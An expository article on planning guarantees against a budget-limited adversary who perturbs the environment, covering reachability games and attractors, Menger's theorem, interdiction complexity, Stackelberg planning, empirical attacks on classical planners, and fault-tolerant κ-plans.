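# Planning guarantees against an adversary who can perturb the environment

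## What does it mean to guarantee success against an adversary?

Planning means choosing actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. In adversarial planning, a second party, the adversary, can change the agent's environment by closing a road, making an action fail, or shifting the odds that an action has its usual effect. The question is whether the agent can still be certain of reaching the goal. This question is interesting only if the adversary is limited, since one that could close every road at once could stop any agent.

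Such problems arise in network security, robotics and software verification. *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2023) describes a message that must pass through an internet provider's routers to reach a company's terminals while an intruder disables routers, and a supplier robot that must get past an opponent's traps to a drop-off zone. The mathematics is older than these applications. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of treating a system and its environment as two players to a 1965 technical report by McNaughton, who wanted a method for constructing a system automatically from a logical description of what it should do. Landweber found an error in McNaughton's proof, and McNaughton left it to him to publish the complete solution.

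### Players, budget and strategy

A *state* is a description of everything about the situation at one moment that affects what can happen next. In each state the *agent* chooses from the available actions, trying to reach any one of a set of states called the *goal*. The *nominal model* describes how the environment behaves when the adversary does nothing. A *perturbation* is one change that the *adversary* may make to the environment, and the *budget* limits the number of perturbations or, in some models, their total size. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each perturbation after seeing what the agent has done so far.

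The adversary can be imaginary. An engineer who wants a robot to survive any two faults can imagine an opponent who picks the two worst faults and the worst times for them to occur. If the robot can cope with that opponent, it can cope with any two faults that occur by chance.

A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's next move for every possible sequence of events so far. A strategy can send the agent over the bridge if the bridge is open and round by the ford if it is not, whereas a route is a list of moves fixed before the agent sets out. If nothing in the environment is random, the two players' strategies together determine the whole course of events.

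A strategy for the agent is *winning* if it reaches the goal whatever the adversary does within its budget. *Featured Games* (2020) has the usual formal version, which depends on the order of two quantifiers:

∃σ ∀τ: the play that σ and τ produce reaches the goal.

σ ranges over the agent's strategies and τ over the adversary's. The agent has to find one σ that works against all τ. The condition would be weaker with the quantifiers reversed (for every τ there is some σ), because the agent could then choose its strategy knowing the adversary's whole plan. Rock-paper-scissors, an example Bertrand and colleagues use, shows the difference, since some choice beats each choice the opponent can make, but no single choice beats all three.

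### Two weaker kinds of success

Much of automated planning deals with an easier problem. Classical planning assumes that every action has its intended effect, so a plan is good if it reaches the goal in the nominal model. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) calls this "extreme optimism" and contrasts it with the "extreme pessimism" of contingent planning, where the plan must allow for every possible outcome of an action. A budget on the number of faults gives a setting in between. An earlier paper with the same main title (Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, 2004) defined an *n*-fault tolerant plan as one that is robust to up to *n* faults during its execution. This requirement is stricter than that for a "weak" plan, which only has to reach the goal in some possible run, and looser than that for a "strong" plan, which has to reach it in every possible run.

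A high probability of success in a random environment does not guarantee success against an adversary. Suppose that a journey takes ten moves and that each move fails with probability 1 percent, independently of the others. An agent with no provision for failure arrives with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. If an adversary can make any one move fail, the same agent never arrives, because the adversary will always do so. An agent that can tolerate any single failure within those ten moves is certain to arrive against this adversary. In the random environment, it arrives with probability of at least 99.5 percent, since only two or more failures can stop it.

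Only the second figure assumes that failures are independent. A guarantee against an adversary is attractive mainly because it doesn't need this assumption. It holds even when failures cluster or strike at the worst moment, as long as there are no more of them than the budget allows. Beyond the budget, it guarantees nothing. An agent that is certain to survive one failure may be helpless after the second, and if the designer sets the budget too low, the guarantee doesn't apply to the agent's actual environment.

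*Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (Fu, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) draws a similar contrast for robots. Some earlier controllers maximised the probability of completing a task despite faulty motors and noisy sensors. The controller in this paper has to complete the task whatever the environment does, and the environment is assumed to act intelligently against the robot with full knowledge of its capabilities. The guarantee holds only if the task is achievable and the robot, which starts out ignorant of the environment's rules, has observed enough to identify them. The rules must also belong to a class that its learning method can identify. All guarantees of this kind have such conditions. They are theorems about a model, and they hold in the world only as far as the model has the right states, moves and perturbations.

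### Computing the winning region

The basic tool for finding a winning strategy is the *reachability game*. Each position is a point, each possible move is an arrow, and each position belongs to the player whose turn it is there. A token starts at some position, and the player who owns its current position moves it along one of the arrows. The agent wins if the token ever reaches a target position. The adversary wins if it never does, even if play continues forever. Both players see all the positions and moves, and every position has at least one arrow leading out of it. The agent and adversary have many names in the literature, such as Eve and Adam in the textbook by Bertrand and colleagues.

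Here is a game with six positions and ten arrows, where T is the target.

| Position | Who moves | Possible moves | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | nobody (target) | stays at T | 0 |
| 1 | agent | to T or 4 | 1 |
| 2 | adversary | to T or 1 | 2 |
| 3 | agent | to 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 4 | adversary | to 1 or 5 | none |
| 5 | agent | to 4 | none |

The *winning region* is the set of positions from which the agent has a winning strategy. The way to find it is to start at the target and work backwards, adding positions by two rules. An agent's position joins the set if at least one of its moves leads into the set, because the agent can choose that move. An adversary's position joins only if all of its moves lead into the set, because the adversary would choose any other. In symbols, with F for the set of targets:

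A₀ = F

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {agent's positions with some move into Aᵢ} ∪ {adversary's positions with every move into Aᵢ}

In the example, A₀ contains only T. In the first round, position 1 joins because the agent can move from it straight to T. Position 2 does not join yet because one of its moves leads to T but the other leads to 1, which was not in the set when the round began. In the second round, 2 joins because both of its moves now lead into the set. In the third round, 3 joins because the agent can move from it to 2. The fourth round adds nothing, since the adversary can move from 4 to 5, and the only move from 5 leads back to 4. The final set, {T, 1, 2, 3}, is called the *attractor* of the target.

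The *rank* of a position is the round in which it joined the attractor. The agent's strategy is to move from each of its own positions in the attractor to one of lower rank. At 3 it goes to 2, and at 1 it goes to T. Every move the adversary can make from a position in the attractor also lowers the rank. Since the rank is a whole number that falls with each move, the token reaches T in at most as many moves as the rank of the starting position.

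An ordinary path search that used only the nominal model would instead report success from all six positions. It would include position 5 because a path leads from there through 4 and 1 to the target, but that path requires the adversary to make a helpful move at 4.

If the token starts outside the attractor, the adversary can keep it out forever. If an agent's position is outside, all its moves lead to other positions outside, because otherwise the first rule would have added it to the attractor. If an adversary's position is outside, at least one move leads to another position outside, because otherwise the second rule would have added it. In the example, the adversary keeps the token out by sending it from 4 to 5 each time the agent brings it back. From every position, therefore, one of the two players has a winning strategy, a property that game theorists call *determinacy*. Giannetti's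 paper *Games on Graphs* (2024), which shares its main title with the textbook, gives the full proof and also shows that neither player needs a memory, since a winning strategy can depend on the current position alone.

If the starting position lies outside the attractor, determinacy means that the adversary has a strategy that defeats every agent, and the computation of the attractor also produces that strategy. More generally, if no agent strategy σ beats every adversary strategy τ, then some τ beats every σ. In these games, "for every τ there is a σ that beats it" is therefore equivalent to "there is a single σ that beats every τ". The proof requires players to take turns and see everything, so the theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, where players move simultaneously.

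The computation also runs in time linear in the number of arrows, written O(|E|), because the program handles each arrow only once, whereas a naive program would look through all the arrows again in every round. In the linear-time method, for which Bertrand and colleagues give the code, the program keeps a counter for each of the adversary's positions, showing how many of the arrows leaving it lead into the set so far. When a position joins the set, the program traces the arrows that point to it back to where they start. If an arrow starts at one of the agent's positions, that position joins at once. If it starts at one of the adversary's positions, the program adds one to that position's counter, and the position joins when the counter equals the number of arrows leaving it. (This treats adding one to a counter as a single step; on a Turing machine, the classical abstract model of a computer,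 there is an extra logarithmic factor.) Fijalkow (2026), in the *Introduction* to the published edition of the textbook, calls the linear-time algorithm the most fundamental result in the book, and *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) uses the same attractor computation for games with several target sets.

The winning region depends only on the game, not on who plays it. If the game starts inside this region, a winning strategy exists, but a given agent may not follow one. For example, a neural network that learned by trial and error may have settled on a different policy (mapping from observations to actions).

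### Adding the budget to the state

The game so far doesn't limit the adversary to a budget of perturbations. The arrows leaving a position are the same on every visit, but an adversary with a budget of two can't perturb the environment again after doing so twice. We can model this limit by including the number of perturbations left in the position.

How much more the players need to know depends on the perturbation. If it has no lasting effect, as when an action fails and the agent can try it again, they need to know only the current position and the number of perturbations left. Each position then becomes a pair, such as "at the bridge, one failure left". With a budget of *k* perturbations, this multiplies the number of positions by only *k* + 1.

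When the adversary's changes are lasting, the position must include a record of them, because they affect what the agent can do later. Raju and colleagues do this for their network games, in which the adversary also moves about the network. A configuration consists of the agent's location, the adversary's location and the set of nodes that the adversary has disabled. If the agent sees all of that, the game is an ordinary reachability game with more positions, and the attractor computation applies unchanged.

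The board can be much larger than the original map, though, because it contains one copy of the map for each possible set of closed roads. With 20 roads and a budget of two closures, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 copies. With a budget of ten, there are 616,666.

The enlarged game also measures how robust the agent's situation is. The *tolerance* is the largest number of perturbations against which the agent can still guarantee a win. Since the adversary need not use its whole budget, an agent that can win against a budget of *k* can also win against any smaller one. A planner can therefore find the tolerance by raising the budget until the starting position is no longer in the winning region.

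### Four places and one closure

Even a small map shows how much depends on the details of the contest. It has four places, *s*, *a*, *b* and *g*, and one-way roads from *s* to *a*, from *s* to *b*, from *a* to *g* and from *b* to *g*. The agent starts at *s* and must reach *g*. The adversary has a budget of one, so it may close one road.

In the nominal model, both routes work and each takes two moves. With the adversary included, the description so far does not determine who wins. That depends on when the adversary acts, whether the closure lasts, and whether the agent sees it.

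Each choice of those details gives a different game. Suppose the players take turns, a closure is permanent, and the agent sees it immediately. A position then consists of the agent's location (four possibilities), which road is closed (five, including no closure), and whose turn it is (two), for a total of 40 positions. Every position must have an outgoing arrow, so an agent with no open road in front of it stays where it is.

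This construction does not work as it stands if the agent cannot see the closure, because the agent then cannot tell which of several positions it is in and cannot choose its move accordingly. In one of the network examples of Raju and colleagues, an intruder may disable a single router. The agent has a winning strategy for getting its message through if it can see the disabled router at least from the neighbouring routers, but not if it cannot see it at all.

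### How hard is it to decide who wins?

Linear time here means linear in the size of the game board, which may be vastly bigger than the map and budget from which a program builds it. *Computational Complexity* (Mole, 2025) explains that computer scientists gauge the difficulty of a task by how many simple operations it requires. Problems are compared by how fast that number grows with the length *n* of the input, which here is the short description, consisting of the map and the budget. Four classes of yes-or-no problems recur in the study of adversarial planning.

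**P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Deciding who wins a reachability game is in **P** if the input lists all positions and arrows.

**NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a road map allows a tour that visits every town exactly once, since a proposed tour is easy to check even if it is hard to find.

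**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

**EXPTIME** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps for some polynomial *p* in the input size *n*.

Each class contains the one before it. NP is conjectured to be strictly larger than P, but this is unproven. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. EXPTIME, however, has been proved to be strictly larger than P.

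A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem would exist only if classes that most researchers believe to be different were the same.

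The standard complete problem for PSPACE asks whether a logical formula of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* such that…" is true, where each variable is true or false. If "there is" marks the agent's choices and "for every" the adversary's, the formula describes a game in which the players take turns for a limited number of rounds. Games that must end after polynomially many moves therefore tend to fall in PSPACE. If play can last much longer, the difficulty may rise to EXPTIME.

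These results treat the budget in one of two ways, which are easy to confuse. A *fixed budget* is a constant of the problem, such as a limit of two disabled nodes in networks of any size. A *budget in the input* is given with each instance and may grow with the size of the network. The distinction matters because the adversary can close at most *k* of *m* roads in no more than (*m* + 1)ᵏ ways, which is polynomial in *m* if *k* is constant, but there are 2ᵐ possible sets of closures if *k* has no limit.

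Raju and colleagues show that, for an agent that sees every disabled node, deciding whether the agent can win is in P when the budget is fixed and PSPACE-complete when it is unlimited. Domshlak's work on failing actions has a similar condition. The problem can be translated efficiently into classical planning as long as a constant bounds the number of possible faults per operator (a type of action).

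A method that runs in polynomial time for a fixed budget can still look more practical than it is, because the exponent grows with the budget. On a map with 100 roads, an adversary who can close up to five roads can choose from about 79 million sets of closures, and one who can close up to six can choose from about 1.27 billion.

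## What if the adversary changes the environment once, before the agent starts?

In the simplest contest, the adversary makes all its perturbations before the agent sets out, and the agent sees the altered map before it chooses a route. A strategy for the agent then consists of one route for each map the adversary could leave behind. With a budget of *k* road closures, the agent can guarantee success exactly when the following holds:

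for every set X of at most *k* roads, some route to the goal avoids X.

Checking a single set X takes only an ordinary path search, but there are many sets to check. If the agent only has to reach its goal, a theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927 removes the need to check each one.

### Counting separate routes

Menger's theorem states that the largest number of start-to-goal routes with no two sharing a road equals the smallest number of roads whose deletion cuts the goal off from the start. A smallest such set of roads is a *minimum cut*. The agent therefore survives any *k* deletions exactly when there are *k* + 1 routes that share no roads, and its tolerance is the size of the minimum cut minus one.

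On the four-place map, the routes *s–a–g* and *s–b–g* have no road in common, so the agent survives any one deletion. Closing both roads out of *s* stops it, so its tolerance is one. (An adversary who could wait until the agent had reached *a* would need only one closure.)

Half of the theorem is easy, since each deletion can block at most one of the *k* + 1 separate routes. The other half comes from an algorithm that finds the routes one at a time. Suppose the map also has a road from *a* to *b*, and the first search finds the route *s–a–b–g*. The unused roads, *s* to *b* and *a* to *g*, don't connect, so there seems to be no second route. The algorithm gets around this by letting later searches travel backwards along a road already in use, which removes that road from the earlier route. The second search goes from *s* to *b*, backwards to *a*, and on to *g*. This cancels the road between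 *a* and *b* and leaves two separate routes, *s–a–g* and *s–b–g*.

Eventually a search fails to reach the goal. Let S be the set of places it reached. Every road leading out of S is already in use, because otherwise the search would have followed it. No route uses a road back into S, because the search would have followed that road backwards. Each route therefore leaves S exactly once, so the number of roads leading out of S equals the number of routes found. Deleting those roads cuts off the goal. The same computation thus produces either *k* + 1 routes for the agent or a winning set of at most *k* deletions for the adversary.

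Each search takes time linear in the number of roads, and *k* + 1 searches are enough. On a map with 100 roads and a budget of six, the program runs at most seven searches instead of examining 1.27 billion sets of closures. The problem is therefore in P even when the budget is part of the input. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) gives a faster method for very large networks and covers the more general problem in which each road has a capacity. If the adversary closes places instead of roads, one can split each place into an entrance and an exit joined by a single road and use the same method.

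### When the agent must also arrive in time

Suppose the route through *a* takes two hours and the route through *b* takes ten. The agent still arrives after any one closure, but it may need ten hours. If it must arrive within nine hours, its tolerance is zero.

In *shortest-path interdiction*, the adversary deletes at most *k* roads to make the shortest remaining route as long as possible. Interdiction problems of this kind began with military questions about supply networks. *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems* (Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues, 2007) explains that when *k* is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by trying every set of *k* roads. When *k* is part of the input, the problem is NP-hard, as Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber proved in 1995.

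A construction by Khachiyan and colleagues, in which the adversary deletes places, shows why the problem is hard. It starts from *vertex cover*, the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that contains at least one end of every link. To a network with points *v*₁ to *vₙ*, the construction adds a main road from the start through new places *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *uₙ* to the goal. Each stretch between neighbouring *u*'s has length 1. A side road of length 0 joins each *vᵢ* to *uᵢ*, and the original links also have length 0. The adversary can delete only the *v*'s, and it succeeds if the agent has to travel the full length of the main road, *n* − 1.

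If the adversary deletes neither of two linked points *vᵢ* and *vⱼ*, the agent can leave the main road at *uᵢ*, cross from *vᵢ* to *vⱼ*, and rejoin at *uⱼ*, skipping everything in between. The adversary therefore succeeds exactly when it deletes at least one end of every link. A fast method for finding the smallest successful attack would also find the smallest vertex cover.

The same construction shows that Menger's theorem fails for short routes. If three points are each linked to the other two, every shortcut uses at least two of them, so any two shortcuts share a point. Yet the adversary must delete two points to block every shortcut, because after one deletion the remaining two still provide one. The agent can survive any single deletion without having two separate short routes, so counting those routes can understate how many deletions it can survive.

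Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Khachiyan and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the longest delay the adversary can force within any factor smaller than 2. It is also NP-hard to approximate the number of deletions needed to force a given delay within any factor smaller than about 1.36. Lee (2016), in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve any constant factor unless P = NP, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven hypothesis that a certain constraint problem is hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so a program may still solve the problem quickly on a particular road network.

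A set of deletions that delays the agent past its deadline gives the attacker a short proof that the agent can fail, and anyone can check it with one path search. In general, the designer has no known proof that is equally short to show that the agent will always arrive in time.

### A separate budget at each place

The problem becomes easy again if the adversary has a separate budget for each place. It may delete up to *k*(*v*) of the roads leaving place *v*, however many it deletes elsewhere. Khachiyan and colleagues solve this version by extending Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes.

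The program starts at the goal, whose distance is 0, and works backwards. For each place *v*, it lists the lengths of the onward routes found so far, adding the length of each road to the known distance from its far end. The adversary will delete the roads that begin the *k*(*v*) shortest of these routes, so the distance from *v* is the (*k*(*v*) + 1)th shortest length on the list. If the list is too short, the distance is infinite for now. The program then fixes the smallest distance not yet fixed, updates the lists, and repeats. With *k*(*v*) = 0 everywhere, this is Dijkstra's algorithm.

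The method works because making deletions at one place doesn't reduce the number the adversary can make at another. A single set of deletions is therefore the worst case for every starting place.

This version can also give a safe estimate for the hard one. Any set of at most *k* deletions removes at most *k* roads at each place, so setting *k*(*v*) = *k* everywhere never understates the agent's worst-case travel time. However, the estimate may be too high to be useful. On the four-place map with *k* = 1, it is infinite because the adversary can close both the only road out of *a* and the only road out of *b*, even though no single closure can force a journey longer than ten hours.

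Sometimes the adversary can only slow a road down. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (2026) models each attack as an addition to one road's travel time and studies how attacks combine. On the four-place map, a 20-hour delay on either road of the two-hour route adds eight hours to the agent's journey, because the agent switches to the ten-hour route. Delaying both of those roads also adds eight hours. A 20-hour delay on the slower route alone adds nothing, but one such delay on each route adds 20 hours, because the agent's best journey then takes 22. The harm from several perturbations together can be smaller or larger than the sum of their separate harms, so a designer who tests perturbations one at a time can miss the worst combination.

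### Environments described by actions

Automated planning usually describes an environment by facts that can be true or false and actions that change them. An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Thirty facts can describe over a billion states, so computing a minimum cut of the full state map soon becomes impractical. The cut would also be the wrong measure, because it counts individual arrows, and disabling one action removes an arrow from every state in which the agent could have used it.

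*Stackelberg planning*, which Speicher and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the adversary and the agent separate sets of actions that affect the same facts. The adversary carries out a sequence of actions, and the agent then looks for a plan from the resulting state. To let the adversary disable one of the agent's actions, one can add a precondition to that action that the adversary can make false. Researchers have used the model mainly in cyber-security.

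*On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) is the first theoretical study of the complexity of Stackelberg planning, in which the adversary acts before the agent starts. Deciding whether the adversary can leave the agent without any plan is PSPACE-complete. So is deciding whether it can raise the cost of the agent's lowest-cost plan to a given level while keeping the total cost of its own actions within a budget. Classical planning, which has no adversary, is also PSPACE-complete.

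Deciding whether the adversary can leave the agent without a plan is in PSPACE, even though the adversary can have exponentially many possible plans. An algorithm that is allowed to guess can choose the adversary's actions one at a time, storing only the current state. It then checks that the agent has no plan from the resulting state, which also takes only polynomial memory. Savitch's theorem shows that the guessing can be eliminated while still using only polynomial memory.

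The adversary does make the problem harder when plans must be short, meaning that their length is at most polynomial in the size of the description. Classical planning then becomes NP-complete, because a short plan is a proof that anyone can check. With an adversary, the question has a different form:

∃*x* ∀*y*: after the adversary's plan *x*, the agent's plan *y* fails.

After producing an *x*, one must still rule out every *y*. Questions of this form, with short *x* and *y* and an easily checked condition, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. The first level is NP, and all the levels lie within PSPACE. Behnke and Steinmetz show that Stackelberg planning with short plans is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In their proof, the adversary sets some variables in a logical formula, and the agent tries to make the formula false by setting the rest. The adversary can stop the agent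 exactly when some choice of its variables makes the formula true however the agent sets the rest.

This result limits how much ordinary planning software can help. Stackelberg planning can be translated into classical planning because both are PSPACE-complete. But unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers doubt, any efficient translation must sometimes turn short plans into exponentially long ones. The only general type of algorithm so far searches through the adversary's plans and solves a classical planning problem for each.

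A similar rise in complexity occurs outside planning. In *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions*, Grüne and Wulf (2025) consider an adversary who removes a few elements to destroy every solution of a problem. They prove that deciding whether the adversary can succeed is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for many problems that are NP-complete without an adversary. For example, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether closing at most *k* roads can prevent a round tour that visits every town exactly once.

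Simplifying the actions lowers the complexity less than one might hope. The table gives Behnke and Steinmetz's results for several restrictions, with the classical planning results in the columns headed "agent alone". Each problem is complete for the class shown, except for the entries marked P.

| Restriction on actions | Agent alone: is there a plan? | Can the adversary leave no plan? | Agent alone: is there a plan within a given cost? | Can the adversary raise the cost to a given level? |
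|---|---|---|---|---|
| One precondition, one effect that makes a fact true | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Only preconditions that require facts to be true, one effect | P | NP | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| No preconditions, two effects | P | P | NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| No preconditions, one effect, costs vary | P | P | P | NP |

The last row shows that the adversary's problem can be hard even in a simple case. All the agent's goal facts are true at the start, and each fact has one cost for the adversary to make it false and another for the agent to restore it. Choosing which facts to attack within the budget is then the *knapsack problem* of
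packing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, which is NP-complete. If every action has the same cost, the adversary's problem is in P.

### Attacking real planners

An adversary can do damage without finding the best attack. In *Adversarial Planning*, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) built an adversary that uses what it has learned from small problems. Each perturbation removes one specific action, such as flying plane 1 from San Francisco to New York. They prove that finding the best set of removals is NP-hard, because shortest-path interdiction is a special case of it. A road map is a planning problem in which each road is an action.

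To prepare the attack, the adversary generates small random problems from the same domain and finds a plan for each. It removes each action of the plan in turn and solves the problem again, then stores the pattern around the action whose removal raised the plan's cost most. In a maze, the pattern is a three-by-three block of squares. In other domains, the adversary stores a sequence of four states linked by three actions, leaving out facts that never change and treating object names as interchangeable. On a new problem, it explores with its own simple planner and removes the corresponding action whenever it recognises a stored pattern.

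In one set of experiments, the adversary made all its removals before planning began. It knew the starting state, the goal and the available actions, but nothing about the agent's planner, a widely used program called Fast Downward. An attack counted as a success if it raised the cost of the plan or made the problem unsolvable. With up to four removals, attacks succeeded in 71 percent of problems in the Tetris domain, 75 percent in hiking, 86 percent in barman and 95 percent in floortile. Vie and colleagues summarise the success rate as 60 to 95 percent in some domains.

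Problems in two domains were even easier to make unsolvable. In Openstacks, which is about scheduling factory orders, every problem tested became unsolvable after one removal. In a domain based on ground traffic at Munich airport, every problem was unsolvable after two removals.

In other domains, the adversary could succeed without doing much harm. In hiking, four removals raised the cost by an average of only about one unit in the problems that remained solvable. Domains also differed in how easily the agent could work around a removal. If a problem splits into independent parts, such as delivering two packages, a removal that disrupts one part leaves the plan for the other intact. Vie and colleagues use this to explain the lower success rate in a domain about moving data between servers. They report that rate as 41.67 percent in one place and 58.32 percent in another. The two figures add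 up to 99.99, so one of them may be the failure rate.

In a second set of experiments, the adversary added walls to mazes while the agent was moving, and the agent replanned with D* Lite, a route-finding algorithm used in robotics. The adversary always knew the agent's position and goal. In some runs it also knew the rule of thumb that guided the agent's search, and in others it knew the agent's next move as well.

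| What else the adversary knew | Success with one wall | Success with up to two walls |
|---|---|---|
| Search rule and next move | 66.86% | 82.65% |
| Search rule | 57.53% | 79.73% |
| Neither | 60.41% | 82.75% |

The extra knowledge made little difference, perhaps because an agent in a maze has so few possible moves that the adversary can often guess the next one. (Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly lower figures for the last row, 56.52 and 78.98 percent.) Knowing the goal seems to matter more, and Vie and colleagues suggest that hiding it might be one of the few effective defences. A tolerance computed from a minimum cut doesn't depend on hiding the goal, since it holds even if the adversary knows the whole map.

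These success rates do not measure tolerance, because a better adversary might succeed with the same budget where the heuristic one fails. The planner may also account for part of any rise in plan cost, since Fast Downward, as set up here, did not always find the lowest-cost plan. In the server domain, six removals lowered the average cost, apparently because they made the planner search parts of the problem that it had wrongly ignored. Both planners at least search again after the map changes, whereas a trained policy may face a starting state unlike any in its training.

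## What if the agent's actions can fail a limited number of times?

In *fault-tolerant planning*, the adversary can make an action fail when the agent tries it, but only a limited number of times. This adversary acts during the journey, unlike one who must choose which roads to close before the agent sets out. It can interfere only with the action the agent is currently trying, so it has fewer options than an adversary who can close any road at any time.

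Fault-tolerant planning lies between classical planning, where nothing fails, and *contingent planning*, where anything may fail at every step. (Many researchers now call the latter fully observable nondeterministic planning, or FOND planning, as *FONDANT* (2026) does.) Deciding whether a contingent plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, and often none does. For example, if a robot can advance only by a move that may leave it in place, an adversary with no limit on failures can make that move fail every time.

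A *strong cyclic* plan relies on the assumption that an action will eventually work if the agent tries it often enough. The plan may loop, but it never leads to a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant instead limit the number of faults. They argue that real actions usually work and fail only through infrequent errors. Their example is an aircraft with two engines, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both.

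### Counting faults

Jensen and colleagues give each action one *primary* effect, its normal result, and allow it several *secondary* effects, the ways it can go wrong. Domshlak's *Fault Tolerant Planning* generalises this with an *exception model*, a function F that assigns a number of faults to every possible effect. Normal effects count as 0 faults, and abnormal ones count as 1 or more, as the designer chooses.

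An *execution* ρ is one course of events that a policy may produce, with effects e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on. Its total number of faults is

F(ρ) = F(e₀) + F(e₁) + F(e₂) + …

Given a failure budget κ, an execution ρ is *κ-admissible* if F(ρ) ≤ κ. A *κ-plan* is a policy whose κ-admissible executions are all finite and all reach the goal. When every action has exactly one normal effect, a 0-plan is a classical plan.

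This is a reachability game in which the agent chooses an action and the adversary then chooses its effect, with a limit on the total number of faults. Jensen and colleagues solve it by adding the number of faults so far to the state and working backwards from the goal, as in the attractor computation.

Tolerating even one failure can require more redundancy than a machine has. A model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft could include only two of the four original errors, because the spacecraft's electrical system lacked the necessary redundancy.

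### A robot without a spare tyre

Domshlak illustrates κ-plans with a robot that must drive from *x*₁ to *x*₅. The roads from *x*₁ to *x*₂ and from *x*₁ to *x*₃ are safe in both directions. All other roads are unsafe, including those from *x*₃ to *x*₄ and from *x*₄ to *x*₅. On an unsafe road, the robot normally arrives without trouble, but it may get a flat tyre and either arrive or stay where it was. It starts with no spare, but there is one at *x*₂ and one at *x*₃.

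| Budget | What the robot does if nothing goes wrong | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives to *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅ | 3 |
| 1 | Drives to *x*₃, picks up the spare, drives to *x*₄ and *x*₅ | 4 |
| 2 | Drives to *x*₂, picks up the spare, returns to *x*₁, drives to *x*₃, picks up the other spare, drives to *x*₄ and *x*₅ | 7 |

With a budget of one, the robot starts in the same direction as before but stops to collect a tyre. With a budget of two, its first move is different because it must detour to *x*₂. In both cases, if a tyre goes flat, the robot changes it and carries on.

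The robot has to prepare before anything goes wrong. If it follows the plan for a budget of zero and gets a flat tyre at *x*₄, replanning doesn't help, because it has no spare and cannot drive anywhere to fetch one.

No plan is guaranteed to succeed if three faults can occur. The adversary can wait until the robot first tries an unsafe road and then give it three flat tyres in a row without letting it move. There are only two spares, so the tolerance is two. For the same reason, the problem has no contingent plan.

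### One normal effect or two

If each action has at most one normal effect, deciding whether a κ-plan exists is no harder in the worst case than classical planning, even though a κ-plan can branch at every step. Domshlak uses a recursive procedure to prove that the problem is in PSPACE in this case.

The procedure receives a state and the number of faults the adversary can still cause. It guesses an action. For each abnormal effect that requires no more than the remaining faults, it subtracts the faults used and calls itself on the resulting state to check that the agent can recover. If every check succeeds, the procedure moves to the state that the normal effect produces and guesses the next action. It accepts when it reaches the goal and rejects if it has not reached it after 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the number of facts that describe a state. There are only 2ⁿ states, so a longer fault-free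 run would visit some state twice, and the agent could leave out the loop.

Each call inside another has a smaller budget, so at most κ + 1 calls are open at once. Each stores only a state and a step counter, which take about *n* bits each. With 30 facts and a budget of five, that comes to a few hundred bits, whereas a table of all the positions in the enlarged game would have more than six billion entries. The procedure may take a very long time, but PSPACE limits only memory. The procedure also guesses, but by Savitch's theorem a deterministic version still needs only polynomial space.

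The PSPACE result holds even when the budget is part of the input, as long as it is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Since a budget of zero gives classical planning, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

If every execution must be short and the fault budget is fixed, the problem is in NP, because one can write down the whole plan and check it in polynomial time. Suppose each execution has at most *L* steps and each action can fail in at most *b* ways. A single fault can occur at any of *L* steps in *b* ways, so there are at most *bL* executions with one fault and, by the same reasoning, at most (*bL*)ⁱ with *i* faults. A plan of 20 steps with two possible faults at each has at most 40 executions with one fault, 1,600 with two and about 102 million with five. The number of executions is polynomial in *L* only because the budget is constant.

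The argument also requires the possible faults at each step to be few enough to list. *Technical Report* (2024), a paper on systems that must complete a mission within a time limit, considers a broader kind of disruption. It shows that, for one class of planning models, deciding whether the system can cope with *n* disruptions is complete for level 2*n* + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy. With one disruption, the question is whether there is a plan such that for every disruption there is a new plan that still works. Unless some levels of the hierarchy coincide, the difficulty can rise with *n* in this way only if there are too many possible disruptions for a plan to list a response to each.

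If actions can have two normal effects, fault-tolerant planning is EXPTIME-hard for any fault budget. The adversary can then choose between the normal effects at every step without using up the budget. Contingent planning is the special case in which all effects are normal. Two normal effects are enough because a series of two-way choices can simulate a choice among many. For example, three two-way choices in a row give eight outcomes. The recursive procedure no longer works because it would have to branch at each of up to 2ⁿ steps without the budget ever falling.

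Actions that gather information often have two normal effects. A robot that checks whether a door is locked may find it locked or unlocked, and neither result is a fault. The easier case therefore doesn't cover an agent that has to investigate its surroundings, even if its motors fail at most once.

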